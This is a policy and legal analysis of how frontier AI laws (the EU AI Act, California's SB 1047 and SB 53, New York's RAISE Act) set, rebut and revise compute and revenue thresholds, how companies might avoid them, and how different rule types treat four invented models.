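Guidance can also become stricter in practice than regulators intended. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that in 2025 the agency told community banks its guidance "should not be interpreted to" require them to validate models every year. Some readers had probably interpreted it that way. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) similarly clarifies that meeting SS1/23 is not a condition for getting an internal model approved, and that a newly approved firm has twelve months to comply.

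In Kaplow's terms, a standard was turning into a rule without anyone deciding that it should. A bank that validates every model each January knows what it has to do and can easily prove it has done so. But a small bank may then spend as much effort on a minor model as a large bank spends on an important one, which defeats the purpose of having tiers.

In response, the US agencies wrote that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a threshold that Sullivan & Cromwell describe as uniform across the three agencies. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

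Banks don't have to follow the guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank may therefore ignore the recommended methods as long as it controls the risk some other way. However, it can't be sure in advance that an examiner will accept its approach.

### What bank supervisors have that AI regulators lack

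This much discretion is tolerable in finance partly because a bank needs a licence and has a continuing relationship with its supervisor. The OCC (2026) generally lets a bank fix a problem through supervision before taking formal enforcement action. It also tells examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, processes and documentation, which should discourage banks from treating validation as paperwork.

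Examiners also come back regularly. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. An examiner who sees many banks can notice that one of them rates its credit models unusually low.

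Regulators of frontier AI have only some of the powers that bank supervisors have. The European Commission comes closest, because it can inspect developers' documents and models. But developers don't need a licence to train a frontier model in the EU or California, so regulators there have no licence to withdraw. California relies mostly on what developers publish or report. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided how many days of records the outside investigators could see. Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators in AI companies would bring oversight of frontier AI closer to bank supervision, especially if the evaluators could see internal records and a regulator could act on their findings.

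Better access still wouldn't let a frontier developer check its estimate of catastrophic risk against outcomes, as banks mostly can with credit scores. If a score predicts that 3,000 of 100,000 borrowers will default and 4,500 do, the bank soon knows that something is wrong. But a year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and 99% if it is 1 in 100, so such a year is almost no evidence of which estimate is right. A developer could put a model in too low a tier for years without any sign of the mistake.

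Bank supervisors have found generative AI difficult too, even though they can license banks, send in examiners and see banks' records. The three US agencies excluded it from their guidance in April and planned to ask for information on how banks were using it before deciding what else to do.

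## Who may move the line: rebuttal, designation and revision

The American bank agencies were able to replace a 15-year-old document in April 2026 because it was only guidance. A compute threshold in a statute is harder to change, although AI changes faster than banking does. Legislators can let someone exempt a single model, add a single model, or change the threshold for all models. The EU AI Act allows all three, but under California's SB 53 any of these changes requires a new law.

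### Arguing a model out of the category

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that it holds unless the regulated party shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that any model above the threshold has them. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure for contesting that presumption.

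Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP from March to June. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, so the notice is due around the start of the run rather than in June. The notice is due this early because developers plan such runs carefully and set aside the computing power in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble. Under the Commission's guidelines, the notice includes the estimated compute to two significant figures and the method used to estimate it.

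When submitting the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof. This is hard to meet for a model that does not exist yet, so the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results and advises developers to add details such as the model's architecture, data and expected tools. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a stronger case than one at 10^26.

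Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission has to send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and asking for an exemption does not suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. If the developer later makes the model much stronger with reinforcement learning, it would have to notify the Commission again, and the duties could return.

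A developer can't get a model out of the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with good filters still poses systemic risk, and that the filters are part of how the developer meets its duties. This seems right, because if filters were enough to remove a model from the category, the developer would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them.

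### Measured against the leaders

Most rebuttals will therefore depend on the model's capabilities. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission expects this level to change over time.

Suppose the leading models score 60 on some agreed test this year and 80 next year. A new model that scores 60 is in the category this year. Next year, a developer with an identical model could argue that the model is well behind the leaders, but it would be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack, unless defences had improved. So a developer's rebuttal may succeed only because other companies have built stronger models.

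This moving standard compensates for the fixed threshold. More than a hundred models are likely to be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and most of them could hardly count as the most advanced. But the Commission would have to decide each case separately, and the Act does not specify how many models are "the most advanced". Almost every developer could rebut the presumption if the phrase means the top three models, but few could if it means the top thirty.

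*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal analysis from Stockholm University, calls the definition recursive because it describes high capabilities only by reference to the highest current ones. Carey adds that nobody can really establish a model's capabilities until it is on the market or developers have worked with it. Any earlier assessment is an approximation, including the forecasts in a developer's notice.

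The definition also leaves a gap in notification below the compute threshold. A model that matches the most advanced models has high-impact capabilities however little compute went into it, so the full set of legal duties applies to its developer. Yet the Commission interprets the rules as requiring a developer to notify it only if the model crosses the compute threshold, or if the developer heavily modifies a model already in the category. The developer of a small but very capable model would have to recognise that the duties apply and comply with them, but would not have to tell the Commission.

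### Adding a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Either way, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The other criteria are the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks (including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use), reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users.

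Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the decision rests on an overall assessment, and Carey points out that the Act gives no weights for the criteria.

Two officials could consider every criterion and still disagree about whether to designate a distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP that has 12,000 business users and average test results. One could designate it because its reach is large and the Act allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models, while the other could decline because nothing the model does is dangerous. The user count can also understate a model's reach. Companies that download an open-weight model may never register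 with its developer, so a widely used model could have almost no registered users.

The developer of a designated model owes the duties from the day the Commission informs it of the designation. But if a developer crossed the compute threshold and failed to notify the Commission, its duties apply from the day it crossed, and the Commission can fine it. The distinction is fair because a developer can count its own compute but can't predict how an official will weigh the seven criteria for designation.

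A developer can ask for reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after each refusal. It must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. The obvious one is that the leading models have become more capable.

### Changing the number

Individual decisions do not change the threshold, but the Commission can change it through a delegated act, a measure that amends a law within limits the EU's legislators have set. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must do this "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has said it could adjust the value or add other thresholds.

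Carey notes that the EU's founding treaties confine delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law. Changing the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 seems to fall within that limit, since Article 51(3) expressly allows it, but replacing the concept of systemic risk with a revenue test probably would not. Under Article 97 of the Act, the European Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act within three months, and can extend that period by another three.

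The Act is less clear about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it, while the Commission's stated aim of singling out the most advanced models is a reason to raise it. Officials would have to decide which reason should prevail before setting a new threshold.

### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, no decision on a rebuttal, no designation and no change of threshold under these articles had been made public. The Commission was also not known to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires it to publish and keep up to date. It designated ChatGPT on 31 August, but under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That law regulates online services with many users and has no bearing on whether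 the model behind ChatGPT poses systemic risk under the AI Act.

Developers send their notices confidentially, so the silence is not strong evidence that nothing has happened. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so the Office must have at least a rough idea of who they are. If the Office has accepted any rebuttals, other developers can't learn from them what a good argument looks like.

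The European Commission has also had its enforcement powers, including fines, only since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It has prepared for a revision, however. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach among the subjects of six studies from the Commission's research centre.

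### California's two answers

California considered giving an agency a similar power but did not do so. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to set new compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that. The thresholds would have had to cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. In setting them, the agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, similar thresholds in federal law, and comments from industry, academics and the open-source community.

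A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. Its nine members were to include experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, plus one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have stayed in force until it acted.

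The agency could have raised the compute threshold, but lowering it would have had little effect, because the bill also required a model to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The bill used cloud prices, which may be higher than their estimate, but roughly speaking, a cut to 10^25 would have added no models.

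SB 53 gives nobody this power. In its yearly review, California's Department of Technology can only recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". In AGORA's copy of the law, the department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. It reports to the legislature, which doesn't have to act on the recommendations.

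Those criteria favour the kind of definition California already has. Developers and outsiders can check revenue easily and compute fairly easily, but a test of dangerous capabilities would do badly on every criterion. The department's stated goal is also to identify models at the frontier, whereas SB 1047 told the agency to look for danger. A department that follows its instructions is therefore more likely to recommend a different threshold than a different kind of rule, even though the governor's review in November proposed much bigger changes.

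| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change the compute threshold | European Commission | Government Operations Agency | Legislature, by a new law |
| When | When the Commission finds it necessary | At least once a year | Whenever it can pass a bill |
| Who can stop a change | Parliament or Council | Board of Frontier Models | Either chamber, or the governor by veto |
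| Decisions on single models | Rebuttal and designation | None | None |

SB 53 took 265 days from its introduction in January 2025 to the governor's signature. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would grow about 2.7-fold while a similar bill passed. That delay is tolerable if legislators act on every report. The greater danger is that they won't, because a change in the threshold has to compete with hundreds of other bills, and companies that would gain new duties will oppose it.

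In return, California gets a decision by elected politicians who have to vote in public. Moving the threshold is partly a political choice about how much burden to accept for how much safety. An agency may know more about training runs, but it has no special authority on that question. SB 1047's board was meant to combine expertise with political accountability, but it would have been only partly independent because its members would have served at the pleasure of the people who appointed them.

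### How vague a law may be

Courts limit how much of a rule legislators can leave open. In the EU, the principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and predictable enough for people to know their obligations, especially when breaking them costs money. A rule can meet this standard even if some of its terms are inexact and a company needs a lawyer to interpret it.

The AI Act's procedure protects legal certainty better than its definitions do. A developer just behind the leaders cannot easily tell whether its model has "high-impact capabilities", but most developers can tell from the compute presumption whether the rules cover them, and designation imposes no duties on a developer until the Commission notifies it. The procedure works less well for a small, very capable model that nobody has designated. A developer fined for failing to recognise that its model matched the best in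 the world would have grounds to challenge the fine.

American courts can strike down a law as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court stated both concerns in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). It was more lenient towards business regulation in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), because companies can study a law beforehand and often ask officials to clarify it. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is hardly vague at all. SB 53's duty to report deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" is easier to challenge as vague, but large AI companies have plenty of legal advice, and courts routinely apply words like "material" and "reasonable".

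A separate doctrine limits how much lawmaking power a legislature can give an agency. Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, which is a low bar. The Supreme Court upheld another broad delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). State courts apply their own versions of the doctrine. California courts ask whether the legislature settled the basic policy and gave the agency enough guidance. SB 1047 would probably have met this test, since it stated the goal and the factors to weigh.

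The doctrine matters more for Maldonado's proposal that CAISI, the federal testing office, should define frontier models. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, but Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. A bill that used the words "frontier model" without expressly authorising CAISI to define them could leave the definition to judges.

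### Does a movable threshold build in uncertainty?

Carey criticizes more than the drafting of Article 3(64). He argues that the EU's legislators did not know what harm general-purpose models would cause, and turned that ignorance into a legal category. A number like 10^25 does not identify the harm the law is meant to prevent. Letting the Commission revise the number also postpones the real decision, and every revision is based on models that already exist.

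One of Carey's examples is the EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the rules, because catching mainly the large fish removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. The regulators had written the science of the time into law, and Carey thinks the science of AI risk is even less settled.

Carey also argues that companies end up defining the risk. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice that more than a thousand interested parties helped to write, including the developers it covers. Since developers have most of the expertise, Carey expects them to concentrate on risks they can measure. He points to a draft of the code that moved risks to fundamental rights from the list of risks developers had to assess to a list they could consider.

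Carey's claim that the thresholds give no certainty in advance seems too strong, because a developer planning 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows before it starts that it will have to notify the Commission. The uncertainty is mostly about what it must do after that. Carey has a better case there, although the final code names four systemic risks and makes developers send the AI Office their criteria for acceptable risk.

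A threshold that nobody may move also has drawbacks. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, argues that a fixed threshold imposes needless costs on harmless models and makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted as more models cross it. She prefers the EU's approach to that of SB 53, which "requires only annual reassessment". Carey does not want an unregulated market, and a fishing rule that officials could never amend would have been worse than the one they had.

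The Commission can revise the EU threshold, but so far has left it as fixed as California's. Dozens of models had crossed it by mid-2025, and a year later it was still 10^25. The Commission may have good reasons to wait, since a low threshold covers more reasoning models and developers of harmless ones can ask for an exemption.

### Whose judgement, and who can challenge it

Regulated companies have at least as much discretion as officials, although much of the worry about discretion concerns officials. The Commission has to give reasons when it rejects a rebuttal, and the developer can challenge the decision in court. But a developer may never have to explain to anyone why it decided that its model is not among the most advanced, or that an incident did not "materially" raise the risk of catastrophe.

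Limiting an agency's discretion doesn't limit a company's. California's legislators kept control of the compute threshold and gave the Department of Technology only an advisory role. In the same law, they let each large developer write the safety standards it must then follow. American delegation doctrine mainly concerns the powers a legislature gives an agency, so it offers little protection against a law that lets a company set its own duties.

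Wrongful designations are also more likely to be corrected than wrongly accepted rebuttals. A wrongly designated developer has good reason to complain and knows the facts, whereas the people put at risk by a wrongly accepted rebuttal may not know that the Commission made a decision. Publishing the list of systemic-risk models would help, especially if the Commission also listed the models it had exempted and summarized its reasons. The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets, but the fact that a model is exempt is rarely one.

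If a developer never notifies the Commission about a model, the Commission depends on others to report it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A business customer who finds that a supposedly minor model performs like the leading models could use that channel, and the Commission could then designate the model without its developer's agreement.

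## How thresholds are avoided, and the clauses against it

A regulator may never hear about a powerful model because its developer has no duty to report it. Suppose a law applies to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and a developer says it used 9 × 10^25. Better algorithms may have let the developer reach the performance it wanted with less compute, which is the efficiency drift that affects every fixed threshold. It may have planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 and cut the run short to escape the duties, which is lawful avoidance. Or it may have used 1.1 × 10^26 and lied, which is evasion.

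Drift and avoidance look the same from outside because the reported number is true in both cases. Inspections and fines can deter evasion, but only a different rule can address drift or avoidance.

### Why firms gather just below a line

Avoidance pays when a small step over a line brings a large jump in cost. Let T be the threshold, C the compute a developer would use if there were no law, V the value of the resulting model, and K the cost of the duties. The developer crosses the line only if

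V(C) − V(T) > K.

Suppose the duties apply above 10^26 FLOP and cost $20 million, and each tenfold increase in compute adds $300 million to a model's value, after training costs. A developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would lose about $12 million by trimming it to 10^26, so it would trim. Trimming a run of 2 × 10^26 would lose $90 million, so the developer would keep the larger run and pay for the duties. The break-even point is about 1.17 × 10^26 FLOP, so models would probably cluster at the threshold, with almost none just above it.

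Companies can easily trim compute to stay below a threshold because performance improves slowly with compute. They are less likely to limit revenue, since few would turn away $50 million of sales to stay below California's $500 million revenue threshold.

The best measurements of threshold avoidance come from research on French labour law. At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and introduce a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulged from about 46 employees and dropped sharply between 49 and 50. American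 data showed no such bulge.

Every size above 50 also had fewer firms than expected, which suggests that the duties made larger firms smaller too. From this shift, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced French GDP by 3.4%, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Those estimates depend on their economic model, but the bulge is visible in the raw counts. The bulge can't show whether a firm really has 49 employees or only reports 49, though the results held up when they allowed for evasion.

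### Chips built to fit the limit

US export controls on AI chips are a closer parallel because they also use performance thresholds. In October 2022 the government restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a data-transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between chips. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and transferred 600 gigabytes per second. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but transferred 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also lowered the transfer rate of its faster H100 to make the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

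In October 2023 the government dropped the transfer test and tightened the limits on processing. Nvidia then designed the H20 with less processing power than the H100. Its score was 2,368, just under one of the new limits, 2,400. Because the rule no longer limited transfer rates, the H20 kept the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, and its memory was faster. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

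All of this was lawful and public. A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by combining more of them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the controls have no way to prevent this.

### No known case among AI developers

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has trimmed a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but cost and efficiency could explain that. The company has also asked for a lower threshold that would probably cover many of these models.

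The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because outsiders would struggle to see avoidance. The French bulge lies within 8% of the threshold, but Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Garicano and colleagues simulated random errors in recorded firm size, typical errors of a factor of about 1.65 made the effect of the law almost impossible to see in their graph.

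Leading developers may also have little incentive to stay below the threshold. They already publish safety frameworks, and a company with one model above the threshold gains little by keeping the next one below it. The state laws cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, even if their later models are smaller, so the incentive is strongest for a company approaching 10^26 for the first time.

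Legislators could weaken the incentive by phasing duties in as compute increases. If the $20 million in the example rose evenly between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer at 1.1 × 10^26 would owe $2 million and would no longer give up $12 million to avoid it. This works for duties that can vary in amount, such as how many tests to run. It is harder to apply to a duty to report incidents, which has no obvious partial form.

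### Counting every stage together

Without a rule on which training compute to add up, a developer could avoid a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by dividing the training into stages. For example, it could use 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10^25 for an update six months later. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

California therefore counts the stages together, and New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) uses the same wording. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers that later training can take a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not. The act also counts the compute a developer "intends to use", so a company that starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the beginning and can't postpone that status by pausing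 halfway.

The European Commission reaches a similar result by reading the word "model" broadly. It treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run, including work others do on its behalf, as part of the same model, so a new name does not restart the compute count. A developer that merges several models must add up the compute used for all of them. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the total while the model is in use.

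Training split between unrelated companies is harder to cover. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25. New York's definition of a frontier model seems to cover the result, at 1.2 × 10^26. But its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person" used, and neither company used 10^26. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. The act adds up the revenue of companies under common control, so a company can't reduce its total by moving sales to a subsidiary, but the act has no similar provision for compute.

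### When a modified model counts as new

The EU's one-third rule for modifications by other companies compares the compute used for the modification with the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that this test never applies to the original provider.

The European Commission chose a share over a fixed number of operations because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more operations. A fixed number would therefore have been stricter on companies that adapt large models than on those that adapt small ones.

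The second company often won't know how much compute the first one used. If it can't estimate the figure, it applies a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If the original took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 4 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, about twelve times the limit for a company that can't find or estimate the figure.

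For an ordinary model, the new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full duties. The justification is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large modification.

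The one-third threshold is deliberately high. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers by modifying a model "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may reach the threshold at present. It can therefore miss significant modifications. Another company could have repeated the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero to reason, starting from the published base model, and stayed well below a third. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards takes far less compute. Three unrelated companies could also each add 30% of the original compute without any of them crossing the threshold.

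The Commission has some room to respond, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a company that had relied on the published figure could reasonably complain if the Commission disregarded it.

### New York's distillation clause

Distillation is a more serious gap, because the compute that produced the ability went into a different model. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the first version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* defined distillation as any supervised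 learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

Lapowsky reported for Transformer, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that the clause was meant to reach companies such as DeepSeek. It probably would not have. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. At $6 million per model, a company that only distilled models would have had to make 17 of them to pass the act's $100 million spending test. The stronger model being distilled also had to be a frontier model itself, and GPT-4 was probably well below the threshold. The clause would mainly have covered small models made by companies that had already spent heavily on large ones.

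Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed the distillation clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her stated reason, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed this by aligning the act with California's law, which has no such clause. Nobody seems to have explained publicly why this particular clause was removed, but it was probably because most of the text was. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that the governor reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's law or veto it.

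Critics told Lapowsky that the rewrite "let China off the hook", and one suspected that a political action committee funded by the AI industry had frightened the governor. The governor's spokesperson replied that donations do not affect government decisions.

The complaint about specificity is partly justified here. The act had no measure of "similar or equivalent capabilities", and developers can avoid a clause that names one technique by using another. The Center for Data Innovation lists pruning and quantization among the other ways to derive a cheaper model from a strong one. Legislators could have fixed the wording by covering any derived model whose test results came within a set margin of the original's, whatever the technique, although someone would have to run the tests. Under the current law, a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

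### The developer's own word

All these clauses assume that providers report the figure honestly. The European Commission lets providers choose their own estimation method and use their "best judgement" to decide whether the result is within the 30% margin, but they must document their assumptions, which an inspector can check.

New York requires less, since large developers do not have to give a compute figure in either the transparency report or the disclosure statement they file with the state. A developer that decides it is below the 10^26 threshold files nothing, so the state has no figure to check.

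Ansari found that the EU, the United States under the revoked executive order, and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify compute figures or confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Cloud providers' billing records can be used now, but each provider's records cover only its own customers, and none cover computers that developers own. Chips that count their own operations would provide better evidence. Ansari cites estimates that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they are unlikely to help before the early 2030s. He argues that they do not need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence.

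Until then, concealment is risky mainly because employees know about it. A large training run involves many people, and California protects those who report dangers or violations. Cooley points out that New York's amendments removed the RAISE Act's section on whistleblower protection. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. If compliance really cost $20 million, a $1 million fine would not deter anyone by itself. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent for a large company.

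No regulator is publicly known to have caught a developer misreporting its compute, but with so little independent checking, this is weak evidence of how often misreporting happens.

### Rewording a trigger and shading an estimate

A company subject to a capability trigger can avoid it without changing the model. It can rewrite the trigger, as companies have repeatedly done with their voluntary policies, or test in a way that makes the model less likely to show the ability. A company wants its model to score high on most tests, but it benefits from a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, which it usually runs itself.

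Under New York's law (State Senate, *S. 8828*), large developers define and assess their own capability thresholds. They can reword these thresholds, but they must publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification. They may not make materially false statements about risk, though the law excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could probably satisfy all of these requirements with a weak test that it describes honestly.

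Two additional clauses would help prevent this. One would keep each model subject to the trigger in force when its training began. The other would require companies to test for dangerous abilities with at least the tools and effort behind the scores they advertise, so that weaker testing could not make a model advertised as an excellent programmer look like a poor hacker in the safety report. Neither clause assumes bad faith, and in the one well-documented close call, in 2025, Anthropic erred toward caution by activating its ASL-3 safeguards although the test result was within its own acceptable range.

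A proportionality clause sets no threshold for developers to stay just below, so their incentive is to lower the risk estimate instead. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer expects $50 billion in benefits and considers a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, its mitigation is acceptable when it puts the probability at 1 in 1,000, an expected harm of $10 billion, but not when it puts the probability at 1 in 100, an expected harm of $100 billion.

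Experts could honestly defend either probability, so a developer that chose the lower one would not be hiding anything. An outside assessor would have less reason to prefer the lower one, but no better way to check it. The law could at least require the calculation at both ends of the plausible range, so that a regulator would see that the conclusion depended on which probability the developer chose.

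## Four models put through five kinds of rule

Experts can disagree about a model's risk by a factor of ten, but they have less room to disagree about its training compute or its developer's revenue. The choice of measure can determine whether a developer has any duties. The four models below are invented, and they were chosen so that the measures give different results.

| Model | Training compute | Developer's yearly revenue | Ability |
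| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion | The most capable model on the market |
| B | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 billion (same developer as A) | Nearly as capable as A |
| C | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | $40 million | Distilled from B, ordinary at most tasks but strong at finding software flaws |
| D | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $60 million | A year behind A |

Assume that A and B are about equally dangerous, that C could do serious harm in the hands of hackers, and that D adds little danger because better models are easy to get. An ideal rule would then impose heavy duties for A and B, duties about hacking for C, and very few for D.

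Small specialist models like Model C already exist. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a security model with about 4 billion parameters, made by distillation on top of an open base model. It solves 21.1% of the tasks in one version of the hacking benchmark Cybench, compared with 7.6% for its base. If the base model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, like two small models in the European Commission's sample, its training took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

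### The results

This comparison uses SB 53 and the EU's presumption as they stood in December 2026. The third rule, like the one Anthropic has proposed, applies a 10^25 threshold only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million. The capability trigger imposes duties once a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended software with little human help. Developers run the tests themselves and must treat an unclear result as positive.

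For the proportionality clause, suppose lawmakers required every developer to use "due care", "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". SB 53 mentions this only as a hope in its opening findings (quoted here from AGORA's copy of the law).

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | When the developer knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Full duties: high compute and revenue | No duties for this model: under 10^26 | None: under 10^26 | Basic duties: high compute, low revenue | Before training |
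| EU presumption | Full duties: over 10^25 and clearly a leader | Full duties: over 10^25 and hard to rebut | None unless its abilities or the Commission bring it in | Full duties unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | Before training, except for C and the result of D's rebuttal |
| 10^25, large developers only | Full duties | Full duties | None: too little compute and revenue | None: too little revenue | Before training |
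| Capability trigger | Hacking duties: clearly able | Hacking duties: nearly as able as A | Probably hacking duties, depending on the test | Probably none, depending on where the bar is | After testing the finished model |
| Proportionality clause | The most care: the largest risk | Almost as much care as A | Care about who uses it for hacking | Less care: little added danger | Not for certain until a regulator or court decides |

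SB 53 does badly because it imposes reporting duties for D, which is far behind, but none for B, which is nearly as capable as A. The 10^25 threshold for large developers gives the ideal result for every model except C. Its result for D is partly luck, though, because it exempts the start-up for having little revenue and would do so even if D were as capable as A.

### Whose judgement decides

Anyone who knows a model's compute and its developer's revenue can work out the results under SB 53 and the large-developer threshold. Under the EU's presumption, D's result depends on the European Commission, because the start-up can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission (2025) requires arguments "manifestly calling into question" that the model has high-impact capabilities, and D's use of 20 times the threshold compute counts against the start-up.

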